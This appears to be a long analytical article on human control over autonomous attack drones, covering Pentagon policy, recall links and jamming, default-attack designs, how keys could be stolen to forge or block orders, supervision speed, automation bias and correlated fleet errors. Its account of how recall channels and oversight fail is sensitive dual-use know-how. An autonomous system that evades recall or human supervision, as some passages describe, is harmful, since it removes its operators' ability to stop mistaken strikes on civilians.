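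Testing can find common faults and show which of two versions performs better on the same course, but it can't confirm that a drone has a very low error rate when its software and surroundings keep changing.

### The American rules

The most detailed public rules on this kind of testing are in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Just Security notes that the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition, and that the United States described the vagueness as deliberate in a 2016 statement to the United Nations, because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. The standard doesn't require an operator to control the weapon throughout, so a commander could meet it by choosing a suitable target profile and area, and then launching a drone that nobody can contact.

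The directive also requires senior officials to review some weapons. DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme, described this review as an addition to the testing that every weapon needs. Before formal development begins, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research must approve the weapon. Before troops receive it, the vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition must approve it.

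Many weapons never reach this review because the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defensive systems, such as those that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. How much scrutiny a weapon receives can therefore depend on whether an operator has selected a "specific target group". If the Pentagon regards a swarm hunting a scattered tank formation as semi-autonomous, the swarm needs no senior approval.

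According to SOFREP, Horowitz explained in 2023 that the review also does not cover laboratory work, early prototypes or field experiments. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes a plan from October 2026 to connect robotics companies directly with military units and judge their products partly by performance in combat. This may make the boundary harder to draw, because a unit could already be using a drone against an enemy while its developers still consider it an experiment.

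In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review. Under a law reproduced by ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation, the Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of granting a waiver and give its reason and expected duration. Congress may therefore not learn of a waiver until after troops have used the weapon. The public may learn nothing, as a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

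The directive bans no weapon. Horowitz said so when the Pentagon released the 2023 edition, according to Breaking Defense. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that he thought the edition was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light", because it showed them how to get a weapon approved. Both descriptions fit the text, which sets out steps that a weapon must pass and that a developer can plan for.

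### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon issued the update. In October, Hindustan Times reported the order but no result. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the Pentagon's plans for a new drone command on 2 December without mentioning a revised directive. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline. A law requires it to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days, so Congress might have seen a new text that the public has not. Without that text, it is impossible to establish what changed, if anything.

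The memorandum suggests what a revision might contain, but its aims conflict. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and orders standard testing methods for national security AI within 120 days. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can monitor or correct a drone while it flies without a communications link, so it doesn't meet that definition. The Pentagon would have to either count limits set before launch as enough or accept that such drones are not controllable as the memorandum defines it.

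Congress may write some of the rules into law. NOTUS reported that the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing. The draft would also ban using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, but did not specify what that judgment would involve.

### Whether self-interest keeps unreliable weapons out of use

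Horowitz is less worried than most critics about what a revision would change. He told Schneider that nobody wants weapons to work more than militaries do. Commanders and operators may die if a weapon fails, so they have a strong reason to reject one that tests have shown to be unreliable. He describes armed forces as fairly conservative about new weapons, and says a responsible person would still have to activate a drone swarm and answer for the result. He also considers an autonomous drone better than what armies use now if it hits its intended target more often than a tired eighteen-year-old soldier does.

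Critics doubt that the Pentagon will take the time to find out. Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum to ask how the Pentagon would manage the risks if a revised policy shortened testing or sped up deployment. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians. He added that an enemy might manipulate a hastily deployed weapon to cause such an incident, so that the host country would expel American forces.

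Some evidence suggests that Pentagon teams don't always follow the department's guidance on AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. The office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten posts. These findings make it harder to assume that the military will test and monitor its systems out of self-interest. But the sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and the principles come from a 2021 memo rather than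 Directive 3000.09, so the survey doesn't show that anyone skipped a required weapons test.

Self-interest also protects some people better than others. A commander has a strong reason to reject a drone that might attack its own launch crew, but less reason to reject the drone in the worked example, which hits a tank on about half its flights and a civilian vehicle on most of the others. If the drone is cheap and the tank is dangerous, the commander may still benefit from using it. Horowitz also relies on the law of war, which forbids indiscriminate attacks, but he acknowledges that this depends on the Pentagon following the law. He limits his confidence about drone swarms to the United States and accepts that other militaries may give more cause for concern. Russia's use of drones that choose their own targets against a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia suggests that some commanders will accept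 a high risk to civilians.

Combat exposes drones to real decoys and weather that a test range may lack, so it might correct bad judgments made before launch, as the Pentagon's new buying model assumes. But a drone without a link sends back no video, and the explosion may destroy whatever it recorded, so a crew that sees smoke on the horizon may count a hit when the drone has struck a lorry instead of its intended target.

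## Whether a drone can be stopped after launch

A crew may learn that an attack is a mistake only after launching the drone. A scout might report that families have moved into the farm buildings in the search area, or headquarters might agree to a ceasefire. Whether the crew can still recall the drone depends partly on the enemy's jammers and partly on what its designers programmed it to do when it receives no orders.

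### What a recall needs

In a paper for the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2019) wrote that to take back control of an autonomous system or switch it off, a person needs awareness of the situation, enough time, and either a communications link or physical controls. Nobody can reach a switch on a drone in flight, so the crew have to send a recall order. The order works only if a link carries it to the drone, the drone's receiver is on, and the software can confirm that the order is genuine, all before the strike.

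Time is often the hardest of these conditions to meet. A Russian V2U cruising at 60 km/h would hit a target 500 metres away 30 seconds after choosing it, so a recall that takes 90 seconds to approve and send would arrive a minute too late. The same recall would arrive in time if a ceasefire began while the drone was still 20 kilometres, or 20 minutes, from its search area. Recall is therefore better suited to a change of plan than to correcting the drone's choice of target.

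Physical controls are more dependable than a radio message, but the Pentagon no longer requires them for some defensive weapons. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, compared the 2012 and 2023 editions of the US directive on autonomous weapons, the first of which he helped draft. The 2012 edition exempted a supervised defensive weapon from senior review only if it was in the same place as the people it protected, who could shut it down by hand. The 2023 edition drops that condition, so the people supervising such a weapon may now depend on a radio link to stop it, as a drone crew does.

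### Jamming and the responses to it

A jammer transmits on the drone's frequencies so that the drone's receiver can't pick out the operator's signal. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance they travel through open air. If the operator is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 1 kilometre from it, the jamming reaches the drone 100 times stronger than the operator's signal. A recall order is therefore most likely to fail near the target, where the enemy has placed the jammers.

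Radios can hop rapidly between frequencies to avoid interference, but Hughes wrote in *Keeping the link* (2026) that newer jammers can track and predict the hops. Hughes works for Doodle Labs, which sells radios and benefits if buyers believe older ones no longer suffice. Hughes also wrote that manufacturers use better radios for high-value missions, while many cheap drones carry basic commercial ones and their operators accept that some will lose contact. If so, the drones that armies use in the largest numbers are among the hardest to recall.

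Armies have responded to jamming with fibre-optic cable, relays between drones and onboard autonomy. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable as it flies. Nobody can jam the cable, so the operator can call off the attack until the last moment. However, the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or snap. Hindustan Times reported that Russia was the first to use such drones on a large scale. In 2025 Russia also began using mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals, and it relied on them more after SpaceX cut off its troops' unauthorised Starlink terminals in February 2026. If an order has to cross four links in a row and each works 90% of the time, it arrives about 66% of the time, or more often if the network can switch to another path.

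Cable and relays help maintain the link between a drone and its operator, while onboard autonomy removes the need for it. The central conflict between usefulness and control is that a drone that can attack under jamming without further messages from its operator will also attack when jamming has blocked a recall.

Russia's account of human control is hard to reconcile with some of its drones. McAuliffe wrote in Salon that Russian officials emphasise the ability to alter or deactivate a weapon, or to limit it, for example to certain types of target. Nobody can alter or deactivate a V2U that has no modem after launch, so only limits set beforehand could count as control.

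An autonomous drone can still carry a receiver. It can receive a recall order without transmitting, so the receiver need not reveal the drone's position, and the operator can stay silent until there is an order to send. Jamming might block the order near the target, but the order could get through earlier in the flight or after the enemy had switched off the jammers. The makers of the Zaporizhzhia drones gave up those chances by leaving out antennas. A receiver does add some cost and weight, and it gives the enemy something to attack.

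### What a drone does when it loses its link

Designers have to choose in advance what the drone will do if the link fails.

| Behaviour | What the operator gains | What an enemy with a jammer gains | What happens to civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the attack | Jamming doesn't protect the target | The ability to block a recall, but not to stop the drone | Nobody can call off a mistaken attack |
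| Return | A chance to recover and reuse the drone | Protection for the target, and perhaps a route to the launch site | The danger moves from the target area to the route home |
| Wait in the air | A chance to restore contact | Time to move the target or shoot the drone down | They are safer until the battery runs low |
| Land | An end to the flight in a place the software can choose | Protection for the target, and perhaps an intact drone | They may find live explosives on the ground |
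| Disarm itself | Less risk of an unintended explosion | Protection for the target, and perhaps an intact drone | The falling drone can still injure them, but an explosion is less likely |

An enemy can protect a target by jamming unless the attacking drone continues its attack when jammed, so armies fighting under heavy jamming have a strong reason to choose drones that continue. Chinese state television claimed in January 2026 that the drones in a swarm of more than 200 could plan their own flight paths when jammed, but Hindustan Times noted that nobody had independently verified this.

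Returning home is safer only if the drone can find its way. Monitor.hr's *Kad dron odluči otići "na svoju ruku"* explains that a drone can hover, land or fly home after losing its signal, but that automatic recovery depends on a working GPS receiver and compass. A drone that also loses its navigation data drifts with the wind. An enemy who jams the control link may also jam satellite navigation. Even expensive military aircraft sometimes fail to return. In May 2009, an American Predator lost its data link to the ground station. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009), it did not return to its base, and four months later nobody had located a crash site.

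Waiting helps if the jamming is brief or covers only a small area, but a drone with ten minutes of battery left must soon do something else. Designers can combine several behaviours, for example by having the drone circle for two minutes, then fly back along its route, and disarm itself if its estimated position becomes too uncertain.

The 2012 edition of the Pentagon's directive required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not start selecting new targets by themselves when communications failed. The 2023 edition omits this requirement. However, as Scharre pointed out, it makes clear that a weapon with an autonomous mode needs review even if it also has a semi-autonomous mode. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets after losing contact would therefore generally need senior approval, unless it fell under an exemption for defensive weapons.

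### Attacking by default or only with permission

Suppose a drone has been out of contact with its crew for five minutes when it finds a vehicle that matches its target profile. It will attack if its designers built it to attack unless told to stop, but not if they built it to attack only when authorised. The crew could have stopped either kind of drone while the link was working.

An enemy can jam a drone's radio link, but can't forge a valid order without the right cryptographic keys. Jamming therefore protects the target if the drone needs permission to attack. If the drone attacks by default, jamming only prevents the crew from calling it off, which is bad for the enemy and any civilians nearby. During a ceasefire, the enemy could make a recall more likely to succeed by switching off its jammers.

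Jamming usually persists for a while, which makes repeating the recall less effective. If the drone spends its last ten minutes beside a powerful jammer, all 20 recalls sent by a crew may fail for the same reason. If jamming instead blocked each message independently with a probability of 90%, the chance of at least one getting through would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

A drone designed to require permission can tolerate short interruptions in contact. The crew could keep renewing an authorisation that lasts 60 seconds, so a drone flying at 60 km/h could travel at most a kilometre before the last one expired. Terminal guidance also completes an attack that the operator authorised shortly beforehand. McAuliffe described a Ukrainian module that guides a drone over the final 500 metres, which takes 30 seconds at 60 km/h. Jamming could block a recall during those 30 seconds, compared with up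 to an hour for a V2U without a modem.

Letting a drone attack by default may add little risk over open sea, but over a town a crew would have much more reason to require permission before it attacks. The enemy could then protect any target there by jamming the drone's signal, so commanders who choose this safer design have to accept that some attacks on legitimate targets will fail.

### How outsiders could take over a drone

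Any channel that lets the owner stop a drone might let someone else stop it too. An enemy who could send a valid recall might turn back a whole attack with a single message. If the channel also accepted new targets, the enemy might direct the drones at the people who launched them. An army that can't protect the channel therefore has a reason to leave it out, even though its own crews then couldn't recall the drone.

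Authentication protects against forged orders. In a common method, the crew's equipment uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the order, then sends the code with the order. The drone repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and rejects the order if the codes differ. A 64-bit code has about 18 quintillion possible values, so an outsider can't realistically guess it. The order also needs a counter or time stamp so the drone can reject a recording of an earlier order.

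Authentication shows that the sender had the key, but not that they were authorized to use it. If a technician has sold the key, the drone will accept the buyer's orders as genuine. The army can cancel a stolen key, but a drone that is out of contact won't receive the cancellation. Authentication also can't get an order past a jammer or stop the software from circumventing a genuine recall.

A captured drone may reveal the secrets stored inside it. The unencrypted computers from the Zaporizhzhia strike came from drones that couldn't receive orders by radio. In a drone with a control link, a similarly unprotected computer might expose its keys. If a whole batch shares one key, a single captured drone could endanger all the others. Giving each drone its own key limits the damage, but the army must then distribute and track many more keys.

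Software updates are a harder problem because a malicious one could replace the program that checks orders. The U.S. Department of Defense lists supply-chain infiltration as a possible cause of weapon failure, and it requires repeated cybersecurity tests and protection against tampering. Before troops receive an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Quick updates fix faults sooner but leave less time to notice sabotage. Even a perfectly secure drone could stop working if a supplier cut off a service it depended on.

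Designers can reduce the harm from a stolen key by limiting what the recall channel can do. If the channel accepts only an order to break off the attack and disarm, someone who steals the key can stop the attack but can't choose a new target. An army that wanted to redirect its drones in flight would need a separate, better-protected channel.

### Limits that need no link

Crews can limit what a drone does even if they lose contact with it. The ICRC explains that the law of war requires users to be able to anticipate, control and limit a weapon's effects. Recalling the drone is one way to do that, but a physical limit or a timer can also help. Scharre noted that the original US directive required a time limit for autonomous weapons and that the 2023 edition added a geographic one.

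The simplest limit is the battery, which stops a V2U from searching for more than about an hour even if its software fails. But the warhead may still be able to detonate after the battery runs out, because the fuse may work mechanically or have its own power supply. Even if the fuse doesn't work, the explosive remains dangerous. A self-neutralising drone would disable its fuse after a set time, while a self-destructing one would blow itself up. Self-destruction leaves less behind, but it may kill someone if the drone has come down near people.

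For more than a century, states have regulated weapons that can remain dangerous after their users lose control of them. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". It also forbids torpedoes that do not become harmless after missing their target. The convention doesn't require anyone to be able to recall these weapons, but it limits how long they can remain dangerous. The ICRC (2016) noted that some modern missiles and torpedoes already select their own targets after a crew fires them into a particular area.

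A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons sets standards for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup, such as a battery that runs down and disables it, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If 1,000 drones that came down unexploded met the same standards, up to 100 might remain undestroyed after 30 days, and one might still work after 120. Most states have since banned anti-personnel mines.

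No treaty sets comparable standards for autonomous drones. States agreed in November 2026 to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, but they have no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

The mine rules would need changes to suit drones. Thirty days is far too long for a weapon that needs only an hour to search. An army can also record where it laid a minefield, whereas a lost drone may come down anywhere within its range. A drone that lands beside a road and waits for a vehicle to pass is much more like a mine. States might classify it as one, which would bring it under the mine rules but could take it outside the US directive, which doesn't apply to mines.

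### How long a lost drone stays dangerous

A V2U that loses contact just after launch can fly about 60 kilometres and make one attack. Within about an hour it has either exploded or come down. If it comes down without exploding, its warhead is a serious risk to anyone nearby, but the drone can't search again unless someone recovers it and replaces the battery.

A long-endurance aircraft could remain dangerous for much longer. One that flew at 300 km/h for 20 hours could travel 6,000 kilometres. It might carry several missiles, and if its software could choose targets, it could attack more than once without landing.

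On 13 September 2009 the US Air Force lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large remotely piloted drone, over Afghanistan and had to shoot it down. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) reported that the Reaper was armed and heading towards the border with Tajikistan, and that repeated attempts to regain control had failed. The pilot of an F-15E fighter fired the missile that brought it down. Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* called this the first time a human pilot had to shoot down an errant drone. The wreck hit a mountainside, and the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* recorded no reports of civilian injuries.

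People chose that Reaper's targets, so the main risks were that it would crash or that an armed American aircraft would enter another country. The Air Force could stop it because it knew where the Reaper was and had a fighter close enough to reach it. An army that had lost contact with hundreds of small drones over enemy territory would probably have neither advantage.

A reusable drone could remain dangerous for months, but it has to return for fuel and ammunition between attacks. The ground crew can then refuse to refuel or rearm it, even if every radio order has failed. This gives the owner a dependable way to stop it, as long as the crew remain loyal and the army has not replaced them with machines.

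## Whether people can supervise drones at machine speed

Even with a perfect communications link, an operator can stop a mistaken attack only by spotting the mistake, deciding to abort and sending the order before the drone hits. This requires time and some evidence that the software is wrong. Accidents with an older automated weapon show that a crew can have enough time and still lack that evidence.

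### The time available

Ukraine's recent tests required drones to lock on at 500 metres, a distance that a drone flying at 150 km/h covers in 12 seconds. That may be enough time for an operator to look at one target and abort the attack. If 20 drones attack at once, the operator has an average of 0.6 seconds for each, too little even to glance at every target. If a proper check takes 5 seconds, the operator can check two targets and has 2 seconds left to send an order. The other 18 drones will break off if they need permission to attack, but if they attack by default, they will strike targets nobody has checked.

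Spreading the attacks out would still leave some of them overlapping. If twenty attacks begin at random moments over ten minutes, they start 30 seconds apart on average, but there is about a 33% chance that another will begin during any given 12-second attack. The drones could circle until the operator is free, though this gives the enemy time to hide or shoot them down. They could also lock on from 2 kilometres away, which would give the operator 48 seconds. At four times the distance, however, the target fills only a sixteenth as many pixels, so both the software and the operator are more likely to misidentify it.

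These figures help in judging claims about how many drones one person can control. Chinese state television made the unverified claim that a single soldier controlled a swarm of more than 200 drones in a test by the National University of Defence Technology, according to Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026). The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) describes a similar claim by the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a large defence company, of one person controlling 96 drones.

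If 200 drones attacked within the same 12 seconds, the soldier would have 0.06 seconds for each. So even if the claim is true, the soldier could only have directed the swarm as a group, for example by giving it a task and an area. The 96-drone company's engineers said that their drones could complete a mission together "even with zero signal", which suggests that the drones don't need anyone to check their targets. The number of drones per operator therefore shows how much labor an army can save, but little about how well anyone supervises the attacks.

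Air-defence crews already face this problem. Russia's S-400 system can reportedly track more than 300 targets and engage more than 36 at once, and E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* questions whether an operator can meaningfully supervise such a system. Peter Burt of the campaign group Drone Wars UK said in Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?* that if a system automates too many functions, its operators may be unable to monitor it properly or override it.

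### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. People approved both launches. The Patriots were there to intercept ballistic missiles, but their crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the board of inquiry found that as the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered many missiles from around the world. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

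The Patriot then sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer, most likely because its equipment had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted identification code, but nobody had loaded it into this Patriot battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace.

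The crew saw a radar symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. They fired, but the system had misclassified a Tornado, and both men in the aircraft died. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

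This crew had a minute, five times as long as the operator in the drone example, but they had almost nothing to check the software against. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but considered the rules too weak to protect friendly aircraft.

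On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* (NBC News) reports that two Patriot batteries had each reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre, which ordered the battery apparently under attack to prepare to launch. The two reports may have seemed to confirm each other, but the published summary of the investigation doesn't explain why the batteries misidentified the jet, so it is unclear whether they made the same error or one depended on the other. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that Central Command took more than 20 months to release the findings and decided against disciplinary action.

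The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, examined the wider causes. Over 30 days the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they did so two million times and made one fatal error per million observations, they would be expected to shoot down two friendly aircraft. The drone in the earlier example had the same problem on a smaller scale, since it passed 100 civilian vehicles for every tank.

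The board found that the Patriot's largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor fit for the conditions in Iraq. It recommended new software, displays and training to give operators more control. It also wanted the military to fix the encrypted identification system, which had already performed badly in exercises, and to connect its air-defence systems better.

The British Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out its inquiry's recommendations, which included checking every aircraft's identification equipment after take-off and modifying the Tornado to warn its crew if that equipment failed. The American changes are harder to establish. Hawley led the US Army's effort to make Patriot operators more vigilant (Hawley 2017), but the Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and its public summary lists what the Army should do rather than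 what it had done.

### Automation bias

The Patriot crew had little reason to doubt their system, but people sometimes accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. It can lead a supervisor to approve a wrong target or miss a target that the software didn't flag. People can also reject a machine's advice when it is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

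Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as wing shape. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

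People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. The estimated probability of changing an answer was 20% for those with the least background in AI, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that people learn its limits as they gain more.

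But changing an answer isn't always a mistake, and these figures combine responses to good and bad advice. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have produced 2.5, so they may have been right to take advice. The study is better evidence about who relies on AI than about how often that reliance causes errors.

In a newer study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested people closer to military users. In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

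| Measure | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their answer after correct AI advice, as a share of the same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The table's third row is the most useful for judging a supervisor because it covers only rounds in which the AI was wrong. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. They were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the experimenters described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but this description made almost no difference to the public.

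Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as algorithm aversion, but the row probably overstates how often people rejected good advice. Each cadet had five easier rounds, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, so about 524 of these rounds should have included advice. Kahn and colleagues counted 516, so they seem to have included rounds in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice and there was nothing to change.

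The results are encouraging, though they don't show that trained officers could supervise a swarm. The cadets judged one still picture at a time, with a prompt to reconsider each answer and no lives at stake. A drone supervisor may watch for hours and then have to notice, without a prompt, that one attack among many is wrong. The experiment couldn't measure how often supervisors would miss such an attack. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better target recognition could therefore make supervisors less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

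Horowitz is more concerned about senior leaders than about soldiers in the field. He told Schneider that soldiers have training and standard procedures to guard against automation bias, which senior leaders may lack. A general who trusts a flawed AI summary of the battlefield could send many crews to the wrong place, even if each crew supervises its drones well.

### The dispute over Lavender

Lavender is Israeli software that, according to +972 Magazine and the Guardian, proposes people in Gaza as targets for officers to approve. It has become the best-known example of how little human approval might mean. Early reports claimed that the officers had only seconds to review each suggestion.

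The Israeli military disputes this account. It told the Guardian that it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, Hindustan Times reported. That denial doesn't establish how long officers spent on each name. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of seconds-long reviews are likely incorrect. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders had agreed to accept.

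If that account is correct, Lavender isn't mainly a case of automation bias. An officer who approves a doubtful target because the rules allow it may already understand the software's weaknesses, and better training would not change the outcome.

Whichever account is right, commanders can decide how long to spend reviewing a list of names, but they can't give a drone operator more than 12 seconds without changing how the drone attacks. Reviewing 1,000 names for ten minutes each takes about 167 hours of work, while ten seconds each takes less than three. An army that wants more careful reviews of its list can assign more people or approve fewer strikes.

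### The same error across a whole force

Scharre, who helped draft the original US directive, has argued that people supervising each weapon separately would miss a larger risk, which is that drones with identical software will all make the same mistake in the same conditions and continue until someone notices and stops them. Soldiers tend to make different mistakes because they differ in training, eyesight and judgment.

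Suppose 500 crews each have an independent 1% chance of attacking a harvester by mistake on any given day. They will make an average of five mistakes a day, and rarely more than a dozen. Now suppose that 500 identical drones replace them, and that on one day in 100 the light and the crops cause their software to misclassify every harvester as a gun. The average is still five mistakes a day, but all 500 mistakes happen on the same day. Testers who reported only the average would make the two forces look equally safe.

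Real drones would fall in between, because they see objects from different angles and in different light. The Patriot shootdowns show how much can depend on the particular circumstances. Other batteries may well have had the same broad criteria as the one that shot down the Tornado, yet the Patriots didn't attack every aircraft that descended towards a base. The Tornado also had faulty identification equipment, and the battery lacked the backup code. The F/A-18 shootdown apparently involved a different error, since the Defense Science Board reported that one aircraft was classified as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

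Identical software also has an advantage. Once engineers find an error, they can correct it in every drone that hasn't yet taken off, whereas an army would have to retrain thousands of soldiers one group at a time. This helps less if the error takes a long time to find, which may happen if the drones send back no video.

### How opposing systems could interact

Scharre's second concern is that two automated forces could interact in ways that neither side intended. Suppose two armies face each other across a ceasefire line, and each has software that responds to an incursion by launching twice as many drones as the other side just sent. The wind blows one of the first army's drones across the line. The second army's software launches two drones, the first's launches four, and so on. If each response takes three minutes, the fifth will launch 32 drones 15 minutes after the first one strayed.

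Every drone in this example works as its designers intended. Neither army could have found the problem by testing its own software, because it arises only when that software interacts with the enemy's, which is kept secret. An operator checking individual targets might also miss it, since each one could be a genuine enemy drone. Someone would have to watch the overall pattern and have the authority to stop the launches.

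The usual comparison is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered most of their losses within about half an hour. The two federal market regulators traced it partly to a program selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. Prices began to recover after the futures exchange's systems automatically paused trading for five seconds.

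The comparison with the stock market shows that programs can produce a result that none of their owners wanted, faster than people can understand it. A similar failure in war would be harder to stop, because no one can pause two armies at once the way the exchange could pause trading for everyone. It would also do damage that can't be undone, whereas exchanges cancelled many of the most extreme trades afterwards.

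But the comparison with automated trading exaggerates how fast fighting could spread. Trading programs can exchange thousands of orders in a second, while drones have to fly to their targets, and armies eventually run out of drones. In the ceasefire example, commanders have several minutes to switch off the automatic launches, far longer than an operator has to stop one attack. The danger would be much greater with weapons that travel faster or that both sides already have in position.

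### When people do worse than machines

People make fatal mistakes on their own. In April 1994, two US F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people, according to GAO (1997), the congressional audit office. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

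The opposite happened in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov rightly doubted a warning system that reported an American nuclear attack. His distrust may have prevented a catastrophe, whereas trusting the machine would have saved the passengers on Flight 655, so a general rule to trust or override the software would have failed in one of the two cases. Supervisors need an independent way to tell whether the software is right, and the people who shot down the Tornado had very little to check it against.

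Automation can also do some defensive tasks better than people. Horowitz gave Schneider the example of the Phalanx gun, which an operator can switch to automatic fire when too many missiles approach a ship at once. Incoming missiles are fast and distinctive, there are usually few civilians nearby, and a person decides when the gun may fire by itself. The Defense Science Board judged that the Patriot succeeded in eight of its nine engagements against the missiles it was designed to stop, and probably in the ninth. None of the nine missiles caused damage or casualties.

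A weapon used for defence can still hit the wrong target. The Patriot crew believed they were defending themselves when they shot down the Tornado, because friendly aircraft were flying in the same airspace as the missiles they feared. A drone searching a town for vehicles would also find targets mixed with bystanders, but without the urgency that justifies automatic fire when a missile is seconds from hitting a ship.

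An army that wants a person to check every target would have to plan for it early. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon enters service. At 5 seconds per check and 12 seconds per attack, one operator could handle two simultaneous attacks. A swarm of 200 drones attacking together would need 100 operators, which would remove much of the saving that makes swarms attractive.

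## The argument that such drones would not defer to a government

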